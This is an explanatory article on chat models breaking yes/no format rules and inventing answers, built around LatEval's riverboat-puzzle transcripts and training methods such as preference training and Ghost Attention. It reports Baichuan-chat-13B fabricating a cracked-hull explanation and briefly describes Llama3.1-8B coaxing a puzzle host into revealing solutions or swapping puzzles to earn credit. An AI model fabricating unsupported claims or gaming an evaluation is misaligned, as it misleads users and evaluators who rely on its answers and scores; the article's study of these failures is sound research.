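# Instruction-following failures in chat models: breaking yes/no rules and inventing answers without enough information

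## Chat models, format rules and missing information

A chat model is a language model that its developers have trained further to reply to users' messages and follow instructions. These models sometimes break simple rules about the form of a reply, and sometimes answer questions without the facts they need. In a hypothetical example of the first failure, a traveller pastes the conditions of a train ticket into a chat window, asks whether the ticket is refundable, and adds "answer only yes or no". The model writes four sentences about fare classes, claim deadlines and handling fees, with a "yes" somewhere in the third. Even if all of it is correct, a program that needs a one-word answer to tick a box can't use it.

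*LatEval* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2023), a test built on puzzle games, includes an example of a model answering without enough information. The chat model Baichuan-chat-13B received a one-line story in which a crowded riverboat capsizes and most of the passengers drown, and it had to find out why by questioning a host. Its first five questions got three replies of "irrelevant" and two of "no". It then answered that an object had fallen into the hull below the waterline and cracked the bottom. Nothing in the story or the host's replies mentions a crack, and the host had just ruled out an underwater collision.

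### Tokens and probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model family, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). In *Baichuan 2*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) enlarged the vocabulary for the second generation of Baichuan models from 64,000 to 125,696 tokens and allowed tokens of up to 32 characters, so that one token can hold a long Chinese phrase.

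At every step the network gives each token $i$ in the vocabulary a score $z_i$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. A low temperature $T$ makes the draw less random by concentrating the probability on the few highest-scoring tokens. The reply ends when the software draws a special end-of-reply token.

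An instruction such as "answer only yes or no" is just more text in the model's input. Its only effect is to raise the scores of some tokens and lower those of others, and no step in the generation process checks whether the output follows the rule.

Some made-up numbers show how much room this leaves. To obey, the model has to produce "Yes" or "No" as its first token, and then the end-of-reply token in place of a comma and an explanation. Suppose the rule pushes the probability of a permitted first token up to 0.95, and the probability of stopping straight afterwards to 0.90. The reply then obeys with probability 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86. That sounds respectable until the conversation gets longer. If twenty such replies were independent of one another, the chance that all twenty obeyed would be about 4 percent. Raise both numbers to 0.99 and it is still only 67 percent. (Real replies aren't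 independent. A model that has chatted once has its own chatter in front of it on the next turn, which probably makes more chatter likelier.)

Lowering the temperature doesn't guarantee a correctly formatted answer either. With $T$ close to zero, the software nearly always takes the top-scoring token, so the rule still breaks almost every time if that token is "Sure" rather than "Yes". A guarantee about format has to come from outside the model, for instance from constrained decoding, in which the software blocks every token that the format does not allow.

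### From base model to chat model

The probabilities come from training, which happens in stages. Pretraining produces a base model, which can only continue text plausibly. Meta pretrained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens. A base model given a question may well continue with another question, because many web pages are lists of questions.

Fine-tuning on example replies comes next. Touvron and colleagues paid annotators to write both a prompt and a good reply to it. They stopped at 27,540 examples after finding that a small, clean set worked better than the millions of third-party examples they had put aside. During this stage they counted prediction errors only on the reply's tokens, so the model was trained to produce only the assistant's side of the conversation.

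Preference training then raises the probability of replies that people, or a model trained on people's choices, rate higher. For Llama 2, annotators wrote a prompt, saw two replies from versions of the model, picked the better one and marked how much better it was. Meta collected about 1.4 million of these comparisons. They served to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt $x$ and a reply and returns a single score $r$. In its basic form the training minimises

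$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the reply the annotator chose, $y_r$ is the one the annotator rejected, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the chosen reply pulls ahead of the rejected one.

The developers then train the chat model to score well. Touvron and colleagues used two methods. In rejection sampling, they drew several replies to a prompt and fine-tuned the model on the one with the highest score. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), they adjusted the model's probabilities directly towards higher-scoring replies, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Yang and colleagues trained Baichuan 2 in a similar way, fine-tuning it on more than 100,000 samples, then training a reward model and applying PPO.

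The score covers the reply as a whole, and annotators at Meta judged helpfulness and safety. A broken format rule could count against a reply only to the extent that it made the reply look less helpful to the annotator, and a chatty, informative reply can look very helpful even when it breaks the rule. The pressure to look helpful can also make replies longer.

### The template

A chat model receives the conversation as one long sequence of tokens, although the screen shows it as separate turns. The chat software builds this sequence from a template that puts special markers around each message. The system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions, comes first, followed by the user's messages and the assistant's earlier replies. The sequence ends where the assistant's next reply should begin, and the model continues from there.

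Markers are tokens like any others, so any extra weight a model gives the system message comes from training. Touvron and colleagues found, for example, that early preference-trained versions of Llama 2 stopped following an opening instruction after a few turns, even though the instruction was still in the text. They fixed this by changing the training data, a method they named Ghost Attention. They attached an instruction, such as to speak French or act as Napoleon, to every user message in a set of dialogues and sampled the model's replies. Then they removed the instruction from all turns except the first and fine-tuned the model on the result.

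After Ghost Attention training, the model followed its opening instruction for more than 20 turns, up to its maximum context length. It also followed an instruction to always answer in haiku, which was not in the Ghost Attention data, though the evidence for this is an illustration rather than a measured rate. The haiku rule is a format constraint, an instruction about the form of a reply rather than its content. So the same instruction in the same position can affect the output weakly or strongly, depending on what the developers trained for.

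### Two kinds of yes/no constraint

A yes/no constraint on answers permits exactly two outputs, while a yes/no constraint on questions permits an unlimited number, because it allows any question that "yes" or "no" would settle.

Situation puzzles, also called lateral thinking puzzles or turtle soup, restrict both questions and answers. A player hears an incomplete story and works out the rest by questioning a host. The player may ask only yes/no questions, and the host may answer only "yes" or "no". *LatEval* also allows the host to answer "irrelevant".

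A few lines of code can check an answer against the permitted words, but a person or another model has to judge whether a question is a yes/no question. Baichuan-chat-13B opened the riverboat game with "What happened?", which clearly breaks the yes/no rule, though its fourth question, "Was anyone drunk while operating the ship?", follows it. Questions like "Did the captain stay aboard or jump?" are borderline because they start like yes/no questions, but "yes" does not answer them.

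Preamble, or text placed before the requested output, also counts differently for questions and answers. In the same riverboat puzzle, Llama2-chat-70B, the largest of Meta's chat models from that year, said it would be happy to play before asking whether the cause had to do with the boat itself. Huang and colleagues rightly fault it for departing from the format their prompt set, but it still asked a proper yes/no question. An answer such as "Sure! Yes." would break an "only yes or no" rule outright. The model's preamble came in its first reply, so an instruction fading over many turns can't explain it.

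### Answering, abstaining and asking

Many questions are underspecified, meaning they lack a fact needed to settle the answer or have several possible readings. For example, a user might write, "My laptop won't turn on. What's wrong with it?" The model can answer ("The battery is dead"). It can abstain, which means declining to answer because it lacks the necessary information or knowledge ("There's no way to tell from that"). Or it can ask a clarifying question to get the missing information from the user ("Does a light come on when you plug in the charger?").

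Which of these is best depends on who has the missing fact. If the user has it, asking is quick and abstaining wastes the user's time. If nobody in the conversation has it, more questions won't help, and the model should abstain. Sometimes there are so few possibilities that the model can answer for each one without asking. For example, if a user asks how long to boil an egg, the model can give one time for soft and another for hard.

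A bare answer to the laptop question is a fabrication. Huang and colleagues use the verb "fabricate" without defining it. Here it means stating as fact something that neither the given information nor the model's knowledge supports. A fabricated statement can still be true, since the battery may really be dead even though the model had no grounds for saying so.

In a labelled guess, such as "It could be the battery, which is a common cause, but I can't be sure", the model names the same cause as in the invented answer but tells the user how little evidence it has. In an ordinary error, the model has information to support its answer but misuses it, or the information itself is bad. For example, the model might misread a reported battery level of 80 percent as 8, or repeat a false claim from its training text.

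In practice, fabrication can be hard to distinguish from error because nobody can list what a model knows. When a model gives the wrong birth year for an obscure poet, an outsider usually can't tell whether it learned the wrong year or made one up. Puzzles in which the host knows the story and the player doesn't are easier to judge, because the transcript shows what information the player had. By that standard, Baichuan-chat-13B clearly fabricated the cracked hull, which it gave without qualification as the reason the boat overturned.

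The problem gets worse when a yes/no question doesn't give enough information to answer it. Replying "I can't tell" or asking a clarifying question such as "Which model is it?" would break the rule, so the chat model can only answer "yes" or "no", with no basis for choosing. A format can avoid this by including an escape option such as "insufficient evidence".

### Llama 2 chat and Baichuan-chat

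Meta launched Llama 2 on 18 July 2023. The chat versions have 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They are mainly English models because English makes up 89.7 percent of the pretraining data and Chinese only 0.13 percent.

Meta released the architecture, a long account of the training, and the weights (the trained parameters), but it withheld much of what went into the chat training. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open Source Generative AI* (2024) lists the preference-training code and the reward model among the missing parts, and the European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 2* entry adds the preference data.

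"Baichuan-chat" covers two generations of bilingual Chinese-English models from the Chinese company Baichuan Intelligence, both from 2023. The model that played the riverboat game belongs to the first generation. Its model card, Baichuan Intelligence's *Baichuan-13B-Chat*, lists 13 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The card calls the model "aligned" but doesn't describe how the company aligned it, so there is no way to trace the model's behaviour in the game to anything in its chat training.

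The second generation, Baichuan 2, has chat models of 7 and 13 billion parameters and a base trained on 2.6 trillion tokens. Yang and colleagues outline its chat training. The weights are public, but the European Open Source AI Index's *Baichuan* entry reports no training code and no information about data sources. Baichuan Intelligence also released a revised 13-billion chat model, and claims on its *Baichuan2 13B Chat 4bits* page that the revision greatly improves how well the model follows complex instructions. A result for "Baichuan2-13B-Chat" may therefore depend on which version the testers downloaded.

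These models are old, and their scores shouldn't be used to judge current ones. They matter here because *LatEval* documents the failures in them and includes the transcripts, though it does not show both failures in both families. In the riverboat game, Llama2-chat-70B added chatter around its questions, while Baichuan-chat-13B ignored the yes/no rule for questions and then made up an answer.

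## The 2023 puzzle test that recorded both failures

Huang and colleagues built *LatEval* to measure lateral thinking, by which they mean exploring many possible explanations, including odd ones, instead of reasoning step by step towards a single answer. Both failures turned up in the games they ran, although they weren't studying format rules or fabrication. They describe the failures in a few sentences beside the riverboat transcripts. They first posted the paper on 21 August 2023 and last revised it on 17 March 2024, and a few details differ between versions.

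### How a game runs

Huang and colleagues chose the test's 325 situation puzzles (an earlier version had 300) from more than 2,000 on English and Chinese websites. They removed duplicates, stories that made no sense, and stories gory enough to make a chat model refuse to play. They also had language models try each puzzle with no clues and dropped any that a model had evidently memorised. The English and Chinese puzzles come from different sites and aren't translations of each other.

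Each puzzle has a short story, which the player sees, and a full truth, which it doesn't. Human annotators, helped by language models, broke each truth down into key clues. The riverboat puzzle has three:

1. A large snake dropped onto the deck.
2. The passengers rushed to the other side of the boat in panic.
3. The sudden shift in weight capsized the boat.

In each game, the model under test is the player, and OpenAI's GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 is the host. The host receives the story, the truth, and an instruction to reply only "yes", "no" or "irrelevant" and to volunteer nothing. The player receives the story, the rules and a format for its replies. It asks one question per round for up to 20 rounds and summarizes the answers so far every few rounds. The rules let it stop early and state its deduction when it decides it has enough information. The host then judges the deduction against the clues.

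Two of the scores use those clues. For a puzzle with a set of key clues $C$, let $Q$ be all the questions the player asked and $a$ its final answer. Question Relevance (QR) and Answer Consistency (AC) are then

$$\mathrm{QR} = \frac{|\{c \in C : Q \text{ covers } c\}|}{|C|} \qquad \mathrm{AC} = \frac{|\{c \in C : a \text{ covers } c\}|}{|C|}$$

The published figures are these values averaged over puzzles and multiplied by 100. The judge decides what counts as covering a clue. A player that asks about a panicking crowd but leaves the crowd out of its answer gets credit for it in QR but not in AC.

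The other two scores are Average Turns, the number of questions before the final answer, and Question Divergence, which measures how varied the questions are. None of the four scores measures whether the player follows the yes/no rule. A player could open every game with "What happened?" and lose points only if that led it to fewer clues.

Question Divergence might incidentally detect some chatter. It measures how many of the three-word sequences in a game's questions are distinct, so a stock phrase repeated every turn could lower it. With GPT-4 as host, Llama2-chat-70B scored lower on the English puzzles (52.3) than the 13-billion version (72.4). But with GPT-3.5 as host, the two scored nearly the same (71.3 and 72.0), so the metric is at best a poor way to detect chatter.

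### The scores

The table gives the English results from the 300-puzzle version, with GPT-4 as host. Bloomchat-176B is an open multilingual chat model with 176 billion parameters, more than any of the Llama 2 or Baichuan models.

| Player | Answer Consistency | Question Relevance | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.2 | 58.4 | 10.2 |
| Llama2-chat-70B | 11.9 | 38.4 | 14.3 |
| Baichuan-chat-13B | 7.4 | 22.9 | 8.5 |
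| Bloomchat-176B | 1.8 | 7.9 | 13.4 |

Even GPT-4's answers covered only about a third of the clues. Larger models didn't do much better than smaller ones. The three Llama 2 chat models, from smallest to largest, scored 11.7, 6.7 and 11.9 on Answer Consistency, and Bloomchat did far worse than any of them.

Dividing Answer Consistency by Question Relevance gives a rough idea of how much of what a player asked about ended up in its answer. The ratio is 0.59 for GPT-4, 0.31 for Llama2-chat-70B and 0.32 for Baichuan-chat-13B. It is weak evidence, because it is a ratio of averages and an answer can cover a clue that no question touched. By this measure, Baichuan-chat-13B used its questions about as well as the much larger Llama model did, and scored lower on Answer Consistency mainly because its questions were less relevant.

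Huang and colleagues read a low number of turns as a sign that the player isn't trying to get information. That fits Baichuan-chat-13B, which asked the fewest English questions in this version of the results. However, GPT-4 asked fewer than two more questions per game and scored over four times as high. ChatGLM2-6B, a small bilingual model, averaged 19.1 of the 20 questions allowed and scored 1.3. A player can stop early because it has found the answer or given up looking, and the average number of questions doesn't show which.

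The host also affected how soon players stopped asking questions. With GPT-3.5 hosting, Baichuan-chat-13B's average fell from 8.5 questions to 5.4, and Llama2-chat-13B's fell from 13.0 to 4.3. Bloomchat's turn count of 13.4 is especially uncertain because it conflicts with the text of the 2024 revision, which names Bloomchat as the model that asked the fewest English questions.

The paper's broadest claim about fabrication is also about Bloomchat, which Huang and colleagues say tends to make up content when it faces incomplete information. They don't give a rate, and one can't be calculated from Answer Consistency scores. A player that ends with "I can't work this out" covers no clues and scores zero, as does one that invents a cracked hull. So the scores don't distinguish abstention from fabrication or give a player any reason to prefer abstention, a problem many other tests share.

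### The riverboat, question by question

The evidence about the two failures themselves is in the four printed games, all on the same puzzle. GPT-4 first asked whether the boat was overloaded, whether there was a storm, whether it had hit something and whether some part of it had failed. The host said no to all four. GPT-4's fifth question was whether the passengers had suddenly moved to one side, and the host said yes. GPT-4 then answered that the passengers moved and the boat lost its balance.

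It had 15 rounds left and never asked what had made them move, so it never found the snake.

GPT-3.5 had the opposite problem. Its tenth question established that an animal had unintentionally caused the accident, and its answer only repeated this. It never identified the animal as a snake, and its answer didn't mention the crowd.

Llama2-chat-70B asked whether the cause had to do with the boat itself (no), whether it had to do with the passengers (yes), and whether the passengers did something to make the boat capsize (yes). All three were proper yes/no questions, and each followed sensibly from the reply before it. But the model padded every one. Its first reply opened cheerfully, and each later reply began with "Great" and announced that the next question, or the answer, was coming. It concluded that the passengers "stood up and rushed to one side of the boat", and added "Is that correct?"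 at the end.

The transcript doesn't support Huang and colleagues' claim that Llama2-chat-70B learned about the rush to one side through its questions. The host had confirmed only that the passengers did *something*, and the model added the standing up and the rushing itself. This was a good guess, since a crowd shifting to one side is a familiar cause of capsizing, and the model did end with a question that presented the answer as something to check. Still, the model also answered before it had collected enough information.

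Baichuan-chat-13B's replies look much tidier. Each question follows a label such as "Question 1:", with no other text. But the first two questions, "What happened?" and one about how many people were in the boat, can't be answered with "yes" or "no". The other three were allowed. They asked whether anyone wore a life jacket, whether anyone operating the ship was drunk, and whether someone had accidentally hit something underwater. The model then stopped asking questions and attributed what happened to an object that had supposedly cracked the hull.

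The host replied "irrelevant" to the two forbidden questions and to the permitted one about life jackets, so the player couldn't tell from the replies that it had broken a rule. A human host would probably have said "yes or no questions only, please", but the three permitted replies don't include that.

### Padding a question and asking the wrong kind

The Llama and Baichuan transcripts show different failures to follow instructions. Llama2-chat-70B asked the right kind of question but added unnecessary text, while Baichuan-chat-13B used the required format for questions that weren't the kind requested.

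*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), another test from August 2023, has names for roughly this distinction. It tested 27 language models on eight interactive tasks, including a situation puzzle game whose host also replies "yes", "no" or "irrelevant". A run ends in "Invalid Format" when the model doesn't follow the format instruction, and in "Invalid Action" when it follows the format but chooses an invalid action. If the rules of the riverboat game ban extra text, Llama2-chat-70B's preamble counts as "Invalid Format" and "What happened?" as "Invalid Action". Liu and colleagues blame both mostly on poor instruction following, but counting them separately, which *LatEval* doesn't do, shows which one a model is prone to.

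The two faults also have different effects. The Llama padding took some time to read, but the host still understood the questions. A forbidden question wastes a round. A yes/no question halves the remaining explanations when both answers are equally likely, so 20 such questions could in principle identify one explanation out of about a million ($2^{20}$). "What happened?" rules out nothing, because the host isn't allowed to tell the story. Baichuan-chat-13B wasted its first two rounds this way.

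A simple program could easily rank the two models in the wrong order. If it rejected any reply that didn't begin with the right label, it would reject everything Llama2-chat-70B wrote and accept everything from Baichuan-chat-13B, including "What happened?" A program that searched for the label and kept whatever followed would accept the Llama questions, but it would still accept the forbidden ones too.

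The next table shows hand counts of both faults and scores for the final answers against the three clues. The generous score accepts the gist of a clue, such as "an animal" for the snake, while the strict score requires every part of it, including the panic. The printed GPT-3.5 game omits questions 2 to 6, so its counts cover only the other five questions and the answer.

| Player | Questions asked | Forbidden questions | Replies with extra text | Clues covered, generous | Clues covered, strict |
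|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5 | 0 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10 | 0 of 5 printed | 0 of 6 printed | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Llama2-chat-70B | 3 | 0 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Baichuan-chat-13B | 5 | 2 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Llama2-chat-70B gets two clues under lenient judging and none under strict judging. Its lenient score ties with GPT-4's, even though it padded every reply. Only Baichuan-chat-13B gets no clues under either standard.

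### How far to trust the judge and the host

Because so much is open to interpretation, the benchmark's scores depend heavily on the model doing the judging. Huang and colleagues compared that model's scores with human ones. For an early version, three of them annotated 20 games, and the rank correlations between their scores and GPT-4's were 0.71 to 0.84. For the 2024 revision, they hired three undergraduates to annotate games on 50 of the Chinese puzzles, and again report a strong correlation.

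A rank correlation compares only the order of the scores, so it would still be a perfect 1 if GPT-4 had doubled every score the annotators gave. There are signs that GPT-4 was a lenient judge. In the early check, people gave GPT-4's answers an average Answer Consistency of 16.2 and Llama2-chat-70B's 3.1, while the automatic scores over the full English set were 34.2 and 11.9. This isn't proof, because the 20 games in the check may have been harder than average, but the automatic scores are safer for ranking players than for measuring how much of a puzzle any of them solved. The check also provides no score for human players, because the people in it only annotated games.

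The annotators also checked the host's replies. GPT-4 got over 90 percent right and GPT-3.5 over 80 percent, but errors accumulate over a game. In the early check, GPT-4 replied correctly to 92.5 percent of Llama2-chat-70B's questions. If errors were independent, a 14-question game at that rate would have about a one in three chance of having no wrong replies.

In the later check, the host made more mistakes with weak players such as Bloomchat and Baichuan-chat-13B. The kind of question these players ask is a likelier cause than weakness alone, which can't explain why the host did best (96.9 percent) in the earlier check with ChatGLM2-6B, whose answers the annotators scored at zero. For example, "What happened?" has no correct reply among the three permitted words, so the host can only pick the least bad one. Host errors may have lowered Baichuan-chat-13B's average, but they don't explain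 the cracked hull, because all five replies in that game were right, or as right as the rules allowed.

Judging only the final answers can also hide how the player got them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Hallucination in Multi-Round Incomplete Information Lateral-Driven Reasoning Tasks*, ran newer models on 176 situation puzzles and then inspected the games that ended in correct answers. Llama3.1-8B got 21 right, but in 15 of those it coaxed the host into revealing the solution or swapped in a different puzzle and solved that. GPT-4o got 55 right and did neither in any of them. Neither problem occurs in the riverboat games, but both are good reasons to read transcripts before trusting a score.

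### Did Baichuan-chat ignore the rule or fail to understand it?

Huang and colleagues write that Baichuan-chat-13B "disregards" the "repeated emphasis" that their prompt put on yes/no questions, and that it then makes up its answer. This fairly describes the one printed game, but that game is very little evidence about the model in general. Two of its five questions were forbidden. Even if the five were independent draws from everything the model might ask, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 5 to 85 percent (an exact 95 percent interval). They aren't independent draws, because they all come from a single game that the authors picked as an illustration.

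The transcripts also replace the rules with a placeholder, so a reader can't see how the "repeated emphasis" was worded or whether the rules explicitly banned extra text. Huang and colleagues say that every model got the same prompt. GPT-4 asked only questions of the right kind, with no extra text, and so did GPT-3.5 in the part of its game that is printed, so the rules were evidently clear enough for some models. They may still have been too long or confusing for a weaker one.

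Another experiment in the same paper points to weak comprehension, whereas "disregards" suggests that the model understood the rule and broke it anyway. Huang and colleagues replayed the English puzzles with GPT-4 as host and gave the player half or all of the key clues at the start. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 got closer to the truth as the clues increased, and stronger players needed fewer questions. Baichuan-chat-13B still couldn't produce the answer when it had every clue. Huang and colleagues conclude that it can't comprehend complicated instructions or put the available information together, which is hard to reconcile with saying that it disregards the prompt.

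This experiment used a cruder score, ROUGE-L, which compares the wording of the player's answer with the wording of the truth. In its balanced form it is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

where $m$ and $n$ are the lengths of the two texts in words and $L$ is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Applied by hand to the riverboat answers, it gives 0.40 for Llama2-chat-70B, 0.31 for GPT-4, 0.24 for Baichuan-chat-13B and 0.11 for GPT-3.5. So the cracked hull, which is entirely wrong, scores more than twice as high as the animal, which is partly right. It earns all of its 0.24 from the words "the", "was" and "of".

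That is a bad way to compare short answers, but it makes the failure with full clues more informative. A player with all the clues can score well without deducing anything. Copying the three riverboat clues word for word would score 0.56, higher than any of the four printed answers. If Baichuan-chat-13B couldn't do even that across the English set, it is unlikely that it understood the rules well and broke one anyway.

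The results on the Chinese puzzles are evidence against poor English as the explanation. With GPT-4 as host, the bilingual Baichuan-chat-13B scored 4.5 on Answer Consistency in Chinese, below its 7.4 in English. The puzzles differed between the two languages, so the gap itself means little, but there is no sign that the model played well in Chinese.

The clue experiment also makes it less certain why Baichuan-chat-13B fabricated the cracked hull in the riverboat game. Missing information is the obvious explanation, but if the model also went wrong when nothing was missing, better questions might not have prevented the fabrication.

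However, the model did follow the rule in the last three of its five questions. It may have picked up the right form from the host's short replies, or it may have understood the rule all along and followed it loosely. Asking the model whether "What happened?" is a yes/no question could help distinguish these explanations. The problem is comprehension if it can't tell, but "disobedience" is the better word if it reliably says no and still asks such questions in games.

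Llama2-chat-70B generated three valid questions in a sensible order and came close to the truth, so weak comprehension of the game doesn't explain why it added extra text. Either the rules never made clear that extra text was unwelcome, or they did and the model's chat training had a stronger effect.

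## How chat training loosens a format rule

Llama2-chat-70B asked sensible questions in the riverboat game but added extra text to every one, so its chat training is a more likely cause of the extra text than a poor understanding of the game. Chat training could lead a model to break a format rule in two ways. It can give the model a habit of adding unrequested text, and it can fail to teach the model to keep following a rule as a conversation goes on.

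### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Fine-tuning on example replies raises the probability of the tokens in those replies. If many of the examples open with "Sure" or "Great question", those words become more likely at the start of any reply, even when the prompt bans them. The model needs examples of replies that obey such a ban to learn the exception.

It isn't clear that Meta's own examples made Llama 2 chatty. Touvron and colleagues print two of them. One is a poem about the periodic table, which starts with hydrogen and has no introduction. The other is a refusal to write a brutal roast, which starts with an apology. Two examples out of 27,540 are weak evidence, and Meta also started the fine-tuning with public instruction data. The team later compared 180 human-written replies with the fine-tuned model's own, found that the model's were often just as good, and concluded that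 it could move effort from writing examples to comparing replies. That gave preference training more influence over the model's style.

Preference training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose annotators see a bare reply next to the same reply with a friendly opening, and pick the friendly one 55 percent of the time. A reward model that fits those choices gives the friendly reply a lead of $\Delta r \approx 0.2$, because $\sigma(0.2) \approx 0.55$. Training for reward with a penalty of strength $\beta$ on drifting from the starting model $\pi_0$ has a known ideal solution:

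$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ is the trained model's probability of giving reply $y$ to prompt $x$. The formula multiplies the odds of the friendly reply over the bare one by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ (a made-up value), that factor is about 7.4, so a model that padded half its replies before training would pad 88 percent of them after it. With $\beta = 0.05$ it would pad 98 percent. Real training only approximates this solution, but it also makes the friendly reply more likely. The annotators chose the bare reply almost half the time, and maximising the score doesn't reproduce that split.

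Rejection sampling has a similar effect. If half the candidate replies have a friendly opening, and the reward model always scores those slightly higher, the highest-scoring of four candidates will have a friendly opening 15 times out of 16.

A format rule can reverse this if annotators mark down replies that break it. If "answer only yes or no" moved the lead from +0.2 to −0.2, padding would fall to 12 percent under the same formula (with $\beta = 0.1$). The result therefore depends heavily on how often such rules came up in the comparisons, which Meta hasn't released.

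### Do reward models still favour length?

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models for length bias using grade-school maths problems. For each problem, they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write a correct solution, a wrong solution and a padded version of the correct one. These averaged about 170, 180 and just under 480 words, respectively. Padding would not change how often a reward model with no length bias scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

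All five models showed a length bias, but not in the same direction. An older model, which OpenAssistant released in 2023, did no better than chance when the solutions were of ordinary length but usually picked the correct solution when that solution was padded, so it was mostly scoring length. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes ranked a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

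So the common claim that reward models score long replies higher is no longer true in general, though it remains a plausible explanation for the behaviour of a chat model from 2023. The newer results also don't rule out a bias towards friendly openings. The padded solutions were almost three times as long as the originals, and a penalty for 300 surplus words is weak evidence of how a reward model scores a short opening such as "Great question!"

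Fein and colleagues also found a correction that takes little compute. They averaged the reward model's internal activations over the padded solutions, subtracted the average for the concise ones, and scaled the result to a unit vector $p$ that tracks reply length. Replacing each reply's activation $h$ with $h - (p \cdot h)\,p$ before computing the reward reduced the bias in both directions without making the reward model less accurate.

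All five reward models tended to score a wrong answer lower when it began with a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure", and their accuracy fell by 22.6 percent on average when the correct answer was hedged. Training on scores like these would remove the hedges but could easily leave the cheerful openings in place.

### Text beyond a sufficient answer

Finished chat models still add plenty of text by default. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, tested 76 of them on YapBench, a set of 304 prompts for which a very short reply is enough. It has 126 factual questions, 118 requests for a single line of code, and 60 inputs that are meaningless or too vague to act on. For each prompt they wrote a minimal sufficient answer, such as "George Orwell" for "Who wrote 1984?" A reply of $L$ characters to a prompt whose minimal answer has $B$ characters then scores

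$$\max(0,\; L - B)$$

The overall score is the average of the three category medians. The models in the table below all finished in the top ten, so most of the 76 models were wordier.

| Model | Overall excess (characters) | Vague inputs | Facts | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| Kimi K2 | 44.7 | 81 | 38.5 | 14.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 66.3 | 138.5 | 58.5 | 2 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 70.2 | 55.5 | 153.5 | 1.5 |
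| GPT-5.2 | 86.8 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, was the least wordy. Across the 57 models with known release dates, newer ones were slightly wordier, but the correlation was only 0.21, so release date accounts for about 4 percent of the variation. Grok 4 Fast added almost nothing to a line of code and about 150 characters to a simple fact. A general tendency to write more can't explain this difference, so it probably comes from how the developers trained the model for each kind of request.

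YapBench measures how wordy chat models are by default, which is the tendency a format rule has to overcome. Borisov and colleagues sent each prompt alone, with no system message and usually no request for brevity, so a model that answers "Jupiter" and then adds the planet's diameter has broken no rule. A long clarifying question and a long guess score the same, so the column for vague inputs doesn't show which models asked for clarification.

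### Wordiness when the model is unsure

A model may also write more when it doesn't know the answer. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, asked 14 models of that period questions whose correct answers had at most three words, and told them to be as concise as possible and use a single phrase if they could. So these models had a format constraint to follow. Any reply longer than three tokens counted as verbose. (The count evidently includes punctuation, since "Pig, donkey, rabbit" was too long.)

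Zhang and colleagues sorted the verbose replies that weren't fully correct into five types:

- ambiguity, such as "It is very large" when the question asks for the size of a dataset
- repeating the question, as in "Pistacia has more species", where one name would do
- enumeration, or several candidate answers in a row, like the three animals above
- extra detail, such as a sprinter's name followed by his time
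- extra formatting, such as quotation marks around the answer

The mix varied a lot. Gemini 1.5 Flash repeated the question in 67.86 percent of these replies on MMLU, a set of exam questions, but on questions about research papers its most common type was enumeration, at 47.62 percent.

All 14 models broke the rule on all five question sets. Llama 3 70B broke it least often, in 13.62 percent of replies on average. The paper's headline rate of 50.40 percent for GPT-4 is GPT-4o's rate on only one set, which asks about whole books and film scripts. GPT-4o averaged 29.39 percent across all five sets. The paper gives Mistral 7B an average of 74.19 percent, which looks like a mistake because the model's five rates average 53.63 percent.

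Verbose replies were also less accurate. Averaged over models and question sets, they contained 12 percentage points less of the correct answer than concise replies, even though a longer reply has more room to include it. Zhang and colleagues also measured uncertainty in four models and found that it rose with the length of the reply.

Their explanation is that the model's confidence affects its choice of first token. When the model is confident, one informative token is much more probable than the rest. When it isn't, the probabilities are flatter, and a safe, uninformative token, such as the first word of the question, can be the most likely. A reply can't grammatically stop after "The", so the model has to keep going. This explanation fits how the software generates text, but the evidence for it comes from individual examples, and hard questions could independently cause both the uncertainty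 and the wordiness.

Zhang and colleagues left out yes/no questions, so their rates don't apply to a rule like "answer only yes or no". Under that rule, "Yes" and "No" are both safe first tokens, and a model with no basis for choosing may produce one of them.

Newer models show a similar pattern on YapBench, where seven of the ten least wordy entries wrote more for vague inputs than for factual questions. But vague inputs also tend to prompt lists of suggestions, regardless of how uncertain the model is.

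### Making an instruction last

All of these habits can break a rule in the first reply. A model can also follow a rule at first and stop following it later in the conversation, as early versions of Llama 2 did until Meta introduced Ghost Attention.

In that training, the model learned to imitate replies that had been generated with the instruction nearby, but it had to produce them with the instruction many turns back. Gunton (2024) points out in *Understanding Ghost Attention in LLaMa 2* that this gives better training data to the network's attention mechanism, which lets it draw on earlier tokens, rather than replacing that mechanism.

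The instructions told the model to act as a public figure, speak a certain language, or enjoy a certain hobby. Meta had the model itself generate the lists of figures and hobbies, to avoid assigning one that was missing from its training data.

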